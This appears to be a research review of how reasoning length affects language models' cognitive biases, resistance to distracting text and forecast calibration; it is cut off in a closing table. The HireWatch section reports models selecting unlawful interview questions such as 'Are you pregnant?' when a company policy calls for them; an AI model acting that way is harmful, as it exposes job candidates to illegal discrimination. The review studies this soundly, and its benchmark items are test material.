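By Kraishan's scoring, the models reliably show anchoring in the human direction and framing in the reverse direction. Scores for loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were negative in all seven models, but five items per bias are too few to establish a reversal. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutrality. A model that maximises expected money would also score negative on loss aversion, because the gamble is worth more on average.

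The reversals could also come from a difference in sign between the two studies' formulas. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan's formula subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. Kraishan writes that the study applied the benchmark's k "as specified". In the supplier example, the rating drops from 5.5 to 4.0, as a person's might. If k is 1, the benchmark's formula gives this drop a positive score. If Kraishan kept that k, the score would be −0.25, and a human-like framing effect would look reversed.

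The same thing would happen to the other four biases with negative scores. Anchoring could be an exception, because the benchmark's full formula can measure how far each answer is from a reference point. If that point is an anchor above both answers, moving toward it gives a positive score in both formulas. In that case, a sign error would produce the pattern Kraishan found, with anchoring positive and everything else negative.

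This does not prove an error, since Kraishan also states that positive scores always indicate an effect in the human direction, and may have adjusted k accordingly. Kraishan has released the scored data, so other researchers can check whether the models gave higher ratings after positive descriptions. If they did, framing was not reversed. The comparisons of magnitude would hold in either case.

With more reasoning, the average signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative (p = .018 and p = .010), which Kraishan interprets as a drift further from the human pattern. If the signs are wrong, most of these biases moved toward the human pattern instead.

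### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also tried telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring items. The anchoring score fell on all five items, by 0.015 on average. On the items' scale of 0% to 100%, the anchor shifted answers by about 16 percentage points, and the instruction reduced that shift by about 1.5 points.

This evidence is promising but uncertain (p = .057). A simpler test, which counts only how many items moved in the helpful direction, gave p = .063. That is the lowest value possible with five items, so the test could not have reached the usual .05 threshold. Two of the seven models did not improve, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

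The control prompt did not include the instruction, so the instruction's effect on anchoring is hard to separate from its other effects. If restating numbers made the models choose lower percentages in general, the anchoring score would also fall. A control prompt with the same instruction would rule this out.

Kraishan points out that the instruction lowered anchoring on every item, while extra reasoning did not reliably lower it. Both effects are uncertain, and the study did not test the difference between them, so this does not establish that the instruction works better. The instruction is still worth trying where irrelevant numbers are likely to appear, because it is only one line long.

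### Few items, short reasoning and one benchmark

The small number of items is the easiest weakness to fix. With five items per bias, an average effect must be about 1.25 times the standard deviation across items to be statistically significant, even before correcting for testing six biases. Repeating the same five items does not help much, because the uncertainty comes from differences between items. The benchmark has 1,000 tests for each bias, so a larger study would not need new material.

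The models' short reasoning is harder to fix. Claude averaged at most about 800 tokens on any one item, and Qwen3 at most about 3,400. Reasoning models can use tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem, so the study cannot show what reasoning of that length would do. The models stopped well before the larger limits, perhaps because the vignettes gave them little to work out, so a higher limit would probably not have made them reason longer. To get longer reasoning, researchers would need harder decisions or instructions that make the model consider the question from several angles.

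Token counts also exclude any reasoning that a model does in its visible answer. Malberg and colleagues let each model discuss the options freely in its answer, then used a second call to extract its choice. The models still showed the biases, and neither larger nor more capable models were clearly less biased.

All 30 vignettes concern management and come from one set of templates, so the results may not carry over to other decisions. They may also depend on how the test is designed. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested commitment to past decisions in a very different way. They ran newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents that search documents for an answer, and gave them a record of earlier failed searches. As in the escalation vignettes, the earlier work was described as either the agent's own or someone else's,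 but this made no detectable difference to how often the agents changed strategy. However, some agents were less likely to change strategy after seeing the failed searches than after seeing a neutral record of the same length. A test that varies only who made the decision can therefore miss a tendency to continue with a failing plan. Xiao and Yu did not vary reasoning.

### A benchmark on which reasoning models did better

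Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about reasoning in *The Bias is in the Details*. They tested 45 models on 220 scenarios covering eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. Their resistance score is the share of answers that do not show the expected bias. They concluded that reasoning models resist framing better than other models of similar size, with no comparable gain on the other biases.

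Their own results suggest somewhat broader gains. The table gives the difference in resistance between four reasoning models and non-reasoning models of the same size. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba, and the other three are Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Bias | QwQ-32B vs Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Qwen-32B vs Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Qwen-14B vs Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Llama-70B vs Llama 3.3 70B |
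|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.216 | +0.263 | +0.461 | +0.020 |
| Prospect theory (avoiding possible losses) | +0.110 | +0.058 | +0.032 | +0.058 |
| Interpretation (reading meaning into ambiguity) | +0.168 | +0.108 | +0.028 | +0.125 |
| Representativeness (judging by stereotype) | +0.186 | +0.114 | +0.098 | −0.089 |
| Confirmation | +0.065 | +0.041 | −0.021 | 0.000 |
| Anchoring | +0.053 | +0.005 | −0.013 | −0.026 |
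| Availability | +0.013 | −0.008 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | +0.040 | +0.105 | −0.197 | −0.111 |

Resistance to framing improved most in the three Qwen comparisons, but QwQ-32B did better on all eight biases. Resistance to two other biases rose in all four comparisons. The Llama model gained almost nothing on average. Anchoring barely changed in any comparison, which fits Kraishan's finding that it persists with reasoning.

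The two studies' results on framing may differ because they used different kinds of questions. Knipper and colleagues illustrate framing with a choice between a surgeon whose patients die in 11% of operations and one who succeeds in 83%. A model that reasons can subtract 11 from 100 and see that the first surgeon is better. In Kraishan's framing items, the model sees only one description and gives a rating, and no calculation determines the right rating. Reasoning would help only if it led the model to consider the opposite description and adjust its rating.

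The scoring differs too. Knipper and colleagues count an answer as biased only if it goes in the expected direction, so a model that reversed the human pattern would appear resistant to bias. Kraishan notes that both findings could therefore be true of the same model.

These comparisons are also between sibling models, so the gains may come from differences in training. Reasoning was not necessary for a high score. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had the highest average resistance, at 0.822, but GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 0.821.

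## Tasks containing information that should be ignored

The bias vignettes mostly tested one irrelevant detail at a time. Other researchers have put several distracting details into a prompt and varied how long the model reasoned. Longer reasoning made some 2025 models less accurate on these tasks, most consistently Anthropic's Claude models. Results for newer models are mixed. In a hiring task, turning reasoning on led two models to choose unlawful interview questions more often when a company policy called for them.

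### Predicting a student's grade

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the task closest to forecasting, a model is given a student's gender, stress level, and daily hours of study, sleep, social life, physical activity and extracurricular activities, and predicts the student's grade from 0 to 10. The researchers used 500 students from a public dataset and scored each model by root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of its errors in grade points.

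Study hours are the best predictor of grades. The correlation is 0.73, so a straight line based on study hours alone would explain about half of the variation. Several other features have little or no correlation with grades.

With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4 gave the other features only slightly too much weight. As its reasoning got longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep, stress and physical activity. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. Its longest reasoning included the claim that the student's nine daily hours of physical activity must be exhausting.

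The researchers varied reasoning length in two main ways. In the first, they set a reasoning budget and told the model it must use the full amount. In the second, they set no budget, collected five answers per student and ranked them by reasoning length. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer. "Worse" and "better" mean that the error rose or fell by more than 0.05 grade points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

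| Model | Told to use the whole budget | Free to choose the length | Whole budget, with graded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Worse | Worse | Flat |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Unclear | Unclear | Flat |
| Claude Opus 4 | Worse | Unclear | Flat |
| o3-mini | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| o4-mini | Unclear | Flat | Flat |
| o3 | Unclear | Flat | Flat |
| Qwen3-32B | Better | Unclear | Flat |
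| QwQ-32B | Unclear | Unclear | Flat |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Worse | Unclear | Flat |

Longer reasoning clearly reduced accuracy in four of the nine models when they had to use the whole reasoning budget, but in only two when they could stop early. The two Claude 4 models also lost less accuracy when told that they did not need to use the whole budget. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from pushing a model to continue after it has an answer.

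The models' mistake may also be more reasonable than it looks. In four student records printed in the paper, the five time figures add up to exactly 24 hours, which leaves no time for meals or travel. "Physical activity" may just be whatever time was left over, and nine hours of it would then be weak evidence of exhaustion. Stress is also misleading. Three students in one prompt who studied for at least nine hours a day all reported high stress, and their grades were between 8.4 and 9.28. A model that has seen no grades cannot determine these things about the dataset. In its long reasoning, Opus 4 applied plausible beliefs about real students to numbers that did not fit them.

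Adding 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt largely fixed the problem. All nine models made smaller errors, and only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. The models' reasoning suggests that they looked for the most similar student and started from that student's grade. For example, when predicting the grade of a student who studied 9.5 hours a day, Opus 4 found one who studied 9.4 hours and had a grade of 8.98. It predicted 8.9, and the correct grade was 8.98.

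However, the examples have to resemble the new case. Gema and colleagues built a version of the data in which students who study more have higher grades overall but lower grades within each subgroup. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points with examples from the student's own subgroup, 0.5 to 0.65 with examples from a mix of subgroups, and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from a different subgroup. Longer reasoning did not change any of these errors.

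### Counting two objects

In a simpler task, the model counts two objects while ignoring the text around them. One prompt begins "You have a board game and a video game". It then gives a 13% probability that the games are imported, a friend's view that there are very unlikely to be more than 38, and a statement that the number is probably divisible by 2. The correct answer to every question in the task is 2. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly without reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, its reasoning included the possibility that the answer might be 2 more than once, but it finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

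Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions with numerical distractors like these and 2,500 with snippets of Python code. As its reasoning got longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the numbers, and to about 80% with the code. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got worse with a single numerical distractor, while the Claude 4 models got worse only with several.

By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 stayed close to 100% accuracy with numerical distractors, however long they reasoned. With code distractors, all three of OpenAI's o-series models became more accurate as they reasoned longer when the researchers set the effort level. But even their best accuracy with code was below Claude Opus 4's worst, so they were not better than Claude overall.

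The o-series models had more trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, a room contains n people and there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday. The question is how many rooms there are, and the answer is 1. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, probably because it was then less likely to recognise the puzzle.

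These failures occurred only with some kinds of distractor. Accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points when the extra text was about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment. Longer reasoning also did not lower accuracy on an existing set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, at least for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. The researchers were looking for tasks on which reasoning hurts, so finding some does not show that they are common.

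### Long reasoning or confused reasoning?

A model may make more mistakes because it reasons for longer, or it may reason for longer because it is already confused. Comparing several answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but it does not separate these two explanations.

In the same study, Gema and colleagues also tested nine models on logic puzzles. When the models were told to use their whole reasoning budget, larger budgets made four of them more accurate and had no clear effect on the other five. When the models chose their own length, all nine were less accurate in their longer attempts. Long attempts at these puzzles were probably more a result of difficulty than a cause of errors. The same may be true of DeepSeek-R1's most dramatic result in the counting task, where its accuracy with five numerical distractors fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in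 its longest. Its accuracy showed no clear decline when the researchers set the budget.

The counting task gives stronger evidence that more reasoning hurts Claude. With numerical distractors, all three Claude models got worse as they reasoned longer, whether the researchers required them to use the whole reasoning budget, made using it optional or set no budget. In the first two conditions, the researchers chose the budget and compared each model with itself, so confusion alone cannot explain the decline.

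### Similar tests on newer models

A literature search found no repeat of the grade or counting tasks on models from 2026, but several studies ask a similar question.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading text written for the specific question to 11 existing benchmarks. The misleading text reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0, and gpt-oss-120b's from 72.0 to 50.2. These averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight. Gemini's accuracy fell from 84% to 33% on one test of answering questions from documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. If the models chose how long to reason, this could also be because they reasoned longer when they were confused.

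*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. It reports that models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage reduced their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode. This compares different models, so it does not show how the same model would perform if it reasoned more.

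*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) does vary the effort setting within each model. It tests models on medical questions with added false statements, some of them phrased as rules or expert advice. The table shows how results changed with more reasoning.

| Model | Change in effort | Accuracy without misleading text | Success rate of misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
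| GPT-5.4 | None to medium | 74.9% → 81.3% | 39.6% → 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lower to higher | – | 42.6% → 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to high | 83.1% → 83.5% | 61.7% → 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Lower to medium | 71.0% → 77.6% | 37.5% → 54.0% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly harder to mislead and the Gemini models easier to mislead. All four changes were small except Flash-Lite's, which occurred even though reasoning improved the model's performance on the original questions. The Claude result suggests that the weakness found in 2025 does not extend to every task and every later Claude model. However, the two tasks are quite different, since rejecting a false medical rule takes medical knowledge, while counting two games only requires ignoring the rest of the text.

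### Choosing interview questions under pressure

Text that a model should disregard can also come from someone with authority over it. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) has models act as hiring managers and choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the questions, such as "Are you pregnant?", are unlawful under US federal employment law as the researchers read it, and lawyers reviewed that reading. The outcome is the illegal selection rate, the percentage of chosen questions that are unlawful. Choosing at random would give 25% on average, and a refusal to choose counts as 0%.

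The researchers compared reasoning settings for three models at three levels of pressure. At the lowest level, the prompt described only the job and its working conditions. The middle level added a memo in which a manager asked about candidates' home lives and health. At the highest level, an internal policy required the model to assess such areas. Each figure in the table averages 100 trials, five for each of 20 jobs. The last column compares matched trials with reasoning off and at low effort.

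| Model | Pressure | Off | Low | High | p, off vs low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Job only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Manager's memo | 51.1% | 35.5% | 34.4% | .349 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Company policy | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% | <.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | Job only | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 235B | Manager's memo | 8.4% | 12.0% | 11.5% | .063 |
| Qwen3 235B | Company policy | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% | <.001 |
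| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Job only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Manager's memo | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% | .774 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Company policy | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% | .392 |

Only two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant. Under the company policy, low-effort reasoning raised the illegal selection rate by a median of 6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for Qwen3 235B. The p-values may overstate the evidence, because the researchers ran both models with the minimum sampling randomness, so repeated runs for the same job may have been very similar. Gemini's "off" setting was a requested reasoning budget of one token, which may not have stopped it from reasoning.

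The other differences are harder to interpret. Gemini's average fell by about 16 points under the manager's memo, but the median trial did not change. Claude's average rose under the company policy, but the researchers also had to increase its sampling randomness when they turned reasoning on. Violations did not rise steadily with more reasoning, since Gemini's rate was lower at high effort than at low.

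This task measures obedience as well as the ability to ignore information. A company policy is more relevant than a stray number, and a model might reasonably treat it as an instruction. Human resources professionals also responded to the policy, choosing unlawful questions 11.6% of the time when they saw it and 1.2% of the time when they saw only the job and its duties.

An explicit instruction to follow the law made more difference than reasoning did. With reasoning off, the instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's illegal selection rate from 36.9% to 1.2%, averaged over four kinds of memo. Nghiem and colleagues did not include this instruction when they varied reasoning. Testing the two together would show whether reasoning makes models more likely to follow whatever the prompt contains, or specifically more likely to break the law.

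### Option order at five effort levels

The order of two options is a clearer example of information a model should ignore. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as a choice between loyalty and fairness. They presented each dilemma 40 times and swapped the labels A and B in half of the prompts.

They measured concentration and position lock. Concentration is how strongly a model favours one option, from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same choice every time. A model that picks the same option in 38 of 40 answers scores 0.9. Position lock is the share of dilemmas on which the model's most common answer is the same letter before and after the swap. A model that always answers B has a position lock of 1 but a concentration of 0, so judged by concentration alone, it appears to have no preference.

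Won and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort settings.

| Effort | Answers with any reasoning | Concentration | Dilemmas with position lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 720 | 0.947 | 1 of 18 |
| Medium | 0 of 720 | 0.961 | 0 of 18 |
| High | 24 of 720 | 0.956 | 1 of 18 |
| Xhigh | 81 of 720 | 0.925 | 0 of 18 |
| Max | 157 of 720 | 0.936 | 0 of 18 |

The effort setting changed how often Opus 5 reasoned, but not its choices. This is weak evidence on whether reasoning reduces position effects, because Opus 5 had almost no position lock to begin with and gave 78% of its answers without reasoning even at maximum effort.

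The result is more useful as a warning about effort settings. The model did not reason at either low or medium effort here, so comparing the two would not have tested the effect of reasoning. The same model reasoned on 68.3% of prompts at maximum effort when the researchers wrote the dilemmas in Korean and explicitly turned reasoning on, so the rate also depends on the rest of the setup.

Older models showed more position lock without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 showed it on 11 of the 18 dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line tool, 7 through direct access and 4 with reasoning enabled. Reasoning was off in the first two conditions, so it cannot explain the fall from 11 to 7. The fall from 7 to 4 is weak evidence that reasoning reduces position lock, because a model with no preferences would appear locked on about 6 dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much larger fall, from 18 to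 4, when reasoning was available, but the researchers also changed the software they used to access the model.

### Why longer reasoning might do harm

Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning, which suggests that models try to use every piece of information in the prompt. Longer reasoning gives them more chances to do so. This explanation fits the examples of the 26 games and the exhausted student, but the researchers did not test it directly, and a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it gave an answer.

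*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Of the nine prediction methods it tested, only a language model became less accurate as the researchers added features, even when they only spread the same information across more columns. Extra details can therefore make a model less accurate even when none are false or irrelevant. However, the experiment varied the number of features, so it does not show that reasoning makes the problem worse.

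Two other explanations have more direct support. One is that models go wrong because they do not know how much each detail matters. Four models clearly got worse when they had to use the whole budget, but three of them no longer did once they had graded examples. The other is that models apply a memorised solution to a problem that looks familiar. Accuracy on the puzzle questions rose when distractors disguised the puzzle, although distractors change a prompt in other ways too.

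Lee and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it generates the next one. They found that models gave disproportionate weight to distractors, especially when they answered incorrectly. This could have caused the errors or resulted from reasoning that had already gone wrong. The researchers then trained a small Qwen3 model with an extra reward for identifying, in its reasoning, which information was helpful. On prompts with misleading text, its average score rose from 24.6 before training to 31.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 33.4 with the extra reward, so most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers alone.

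## Forecasts of real events and the confidence attached to them

Researchers can score a forecast of a real event once they know the outcome. The forecast needs a probability as well as an answer, because even the best forecasters are often wrong. Two studies from 2026 varied one model's effort setting on questions about future events, and both found that, with an ordinary search procedure, its probabilities were worst at the lowest setting. Studies from 2025 show that reasoning can raise a model's confidence without raising its accuracy. They also concluded that reasoning makes models overconfident, but their evidence for that is weaker than it first appears.

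### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier skill score compares the forecaster with a simple alternative:

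Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / alternative's Brier score)

The usual alternative is to forecast the base rate, the overall share of events that happen, every time. If 40% of events happen, this baseline scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A positive skill score means the forecaster did better than the baseline.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 70% to 80%, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

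ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out to be "yes", and gets 70 right. The table shows the effect of raising its confidence in each answer from 70% to 90% while keeping the answers the same.

| | 70% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Squared gap when right | 0.09 | 0.01 |
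| Squared gap when wrong | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Brier skill score | 0.16 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |

At 90% confidence the model does no better than someone who says 50% every time, although none of its answers has changed.

The Brier score rises by 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point exaggeration. In general, if an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is

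q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster who knows only q can avoid it. The second is zero only if the forecaster states q. Honest probabilities therefore give the best expected score, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. Expected calibration error is not proper, because a forecaster can bring it close to zero by always stating the base rate.

### GPT-5.5 at five effort settings

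*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of news to AI agents one day at a time. Its 330 questions were based on Al Jazeera articles and included who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The answers became known between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the models' training data ended. On each simulated day, an agent could search the news published so far, see how earlier questions had turned out and revise its forecasts. It had to generate the possible answers itself and could give probabilities to at most five per question.

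Their skill score differs from the one above. For each question it is

S = 1 − Σ (p − y)²

summed over the agent's answers and the correct one. Zero is the score for not answering, instead of the score for stating the base rate. A certain and correct answer scores 1, and a certain and wrong one scores −1. Goel and colleagues give the example of the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. A forecast of 55% for the Seahawks, 25% for the Chiefs and 10% for the 49ers scores 0.725. A forecast of 55% for the Chiefs, 20% for the Bills, 15% for the Seahawks and 10% for the 49ers scores −0.075, so the forecaster would have done better to skip the question.

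GPT-5.5 was the best of the five models tested at maximum effort, and the researchers also ran it at all five of its effort settings: none, low, medium, high and xhigh. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the answer the agent rated most probable was right, was significantly higher at high effort than at the lower settings, but did not improve further at xhigh, where it was 24.8%. The skill score followed the same pattern and improved most when reasoning was turned on at all. Without reasoning, it was "extremely poor", far below the score of zero given for not answering, although accuracy fell much less.

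Overconfidence can produce this combination. If an agent gives one answer per question with confidence c and is right with frequency a, its expected score is 2ac − c². With an accuracy of 25%, it scores +0.06 at 25% confidence, 0 at 50% and −0.36 at 90%. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped GPT-5.5 mainly by bringing its probabilities closer to its actual chance of being right. Goel and colleagues read the open models' reasoning and summaries of the closed models' reasoning, and found that the models used many tokens to decide which probability to state.

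Even at maximum effort, GPT-5.5 remained overconfident on some questions. It assigned a probability of at least 50% to 27.4% of its wrong final answers, and at least 75% to 9.1% of them.

The gain in the sweep may come partly from better evidence, because GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls, such as searches, at high effort. A small gain from high to xhigh could also have gone unnoticed, because with 330 questions an accuracy near 25% is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

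Other runs at xhigh show how much the evidence mattered. When the researchers stopped adding news after the first day, final accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. The agent could still search millions of older articles and kept revising its forecasts, but mostly it became more confident without new evidence, and its skill score ended below zero. When the agent instead answered each question separately, one day before the outcome, accuracy rose to 31.2% but the skill score did not improve, so more information, like more reasoning, can improve the answers without improving the probabilities.

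### A structured procedure for GPT-5.4

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, varied effort on 90 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as a probability. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort with two procedures. In Think&Search, the model alternates between reasoning and searching and then states a probability. In their own procedure, AuditForecast, it has to build the probability in steps:

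1. Choose a quantitative model if one fits the question, look up the inputs and calculate a base probability.
2. Search for relevant facts that the calculation leaves out, and merge any that have the same cause.
3. Give each fact a multiplier, above 1 if it makes the event more likely and below 1 if less likely.
4. Convert the base probability to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply, and convert back.

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The latest price was $296.71, and a standard model of daily price movements gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. GPT-5.4 then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak markets overnight, 0.78 for several recent failures to stay above $300, and 1.12 for good company results. The final odds were 0.229, or a probability of 19%. The shares did not close above $300.

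AuditForecast had a better Brier score than Think&Search at all three effort settings, and also beat the market price. At low effort, Think&Search became markedly worse, while AuditForecast changed comparatively little. This suggests that a model at higher effort follows some of AuditForecast's procedure without being told to, and that a good procedure can partly replace higher effort. But Think&Search also ran far more searches than AuditForecast at medium and high effort, so the extra searching could again explain part of its improvement over low effort.

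A larger test at medium effort shows the size of the difference. The table gives Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Polymarket, 562 questions | Kalshi, 220 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Think&Search | 0.134 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.4, AuditForecast | 0.123 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Think&Search | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, AuditForecast | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| Market price | 0.149 | 0.106 |

On Polymarket, the small model with AuditForecast beat the large one without it. On Kalshi, another prediction market, it came close.

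These questions are unusually well suited to calculation, because 369 of the 562 Polymarket questions were about whether a value would pass a threshold, as in the Apple example. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.252 with AuditForecast and 0.254 with Think&Search, no better than forecasting 50% every time. The effort sweep also had no setting without reasoning, and its 90 questions are too few to measure small differences between settings.

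### The worst calibration error on KalshiBench

A December 2025 benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), seems to contradict these results. Nel tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi about events in October and November 2025. GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort had the highest calibration error, 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.120. GPT-5.2 also used about nine times as many tokens as Claude. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

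The comparison cannot support that conclusion because the models are unrelated. GPT-5.2 ran at only one effort setting, and all five models were prompted to write out their reasoning before answering.

The figure of 0.395 is also doubtful. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer, and then for the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer is "yes". A model that is 80% sure of "no" should write 20. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It probably reported its confidence in the answer it had chosen, so an 80 after "no" meant it was 80% sure of "no" but was scored as an 80% probability of "yes".

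The table compares the models' use of the scale with their calibration errors. The last column is the model's average confidence in its own answer minus its accuracy. A 20 and an 80 both count as 80% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Published calibration error | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 points |
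| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 65.7% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 65.3% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 points |

Claude, which had the best published score, almost always used the scale as instructed, while GPT-5.2, which had the worst, almost never did. Much of the difference in published scores may therefore reflect how the models interpreted one line of the prompt.

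All five models were still overconfident on average. The three that Nel describes as having extended or enhanced reasoning (GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2) had the largest gaps in the last column. This fits the idea that reasoning makes models more confident without leading them to check whether that confidence is justified.

### Confidence in answers to settled questions

Two other studies from 2025 did vary reasoning within a model, but they used questions with known answers, so they tested confidence in knowledge and problem-solving rather than in forecasts.

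Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high levels of reasoning on five question sets, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On questions that the models answered wrongly at all three levels, calibration error rose from low to high reasoning by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals average stated confidence, and the rise means that the models became somewhat surer of answers that stayed wrong. The figures leave out every question on which longer reasoning corrected the mistake.

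Averaged over all questions, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The effect depended on the question set:

- On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high, and calibration error fell by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, where the models were already fairly accurate, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by more.

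The improvement on science questions could come from higher accuracy alone, without the models becoming more careful. If a model says 90% almost every time, its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises toward 90%. Mei and colleagues found that, across question sets, accuracy almost perfectly predicted calibration error for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model. The link was weaker for Claude, which suggests that its confidence depended more on the question.

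What the model reasons about also affected its calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and then rate the answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude became more overconfident.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget requested for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They took 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked the model to guess them.

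| Requested budget (tokens) | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| Best result, between 64 and 192 | 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

The model's labels were 6% too confident on average without reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. A second set of labels covered how certain experts are that various substances and exposures cause cancer. On that set, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

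This is evidence that a modest amount of reasoning made one model's judgements worse. But the task measured how well the model predicted experts' confidence, not how well calibrated it was. A model could predict the experts' labels badly and still estimate accurately how often its own answers are right. Accuracy on the climate statements also returned to its starting level at the largest reasoning budget.

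### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table sets out the main ones.

| Study | Models | Could search? | Questions | Result of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Yes | Future events | Better probabilities, up to high effort |
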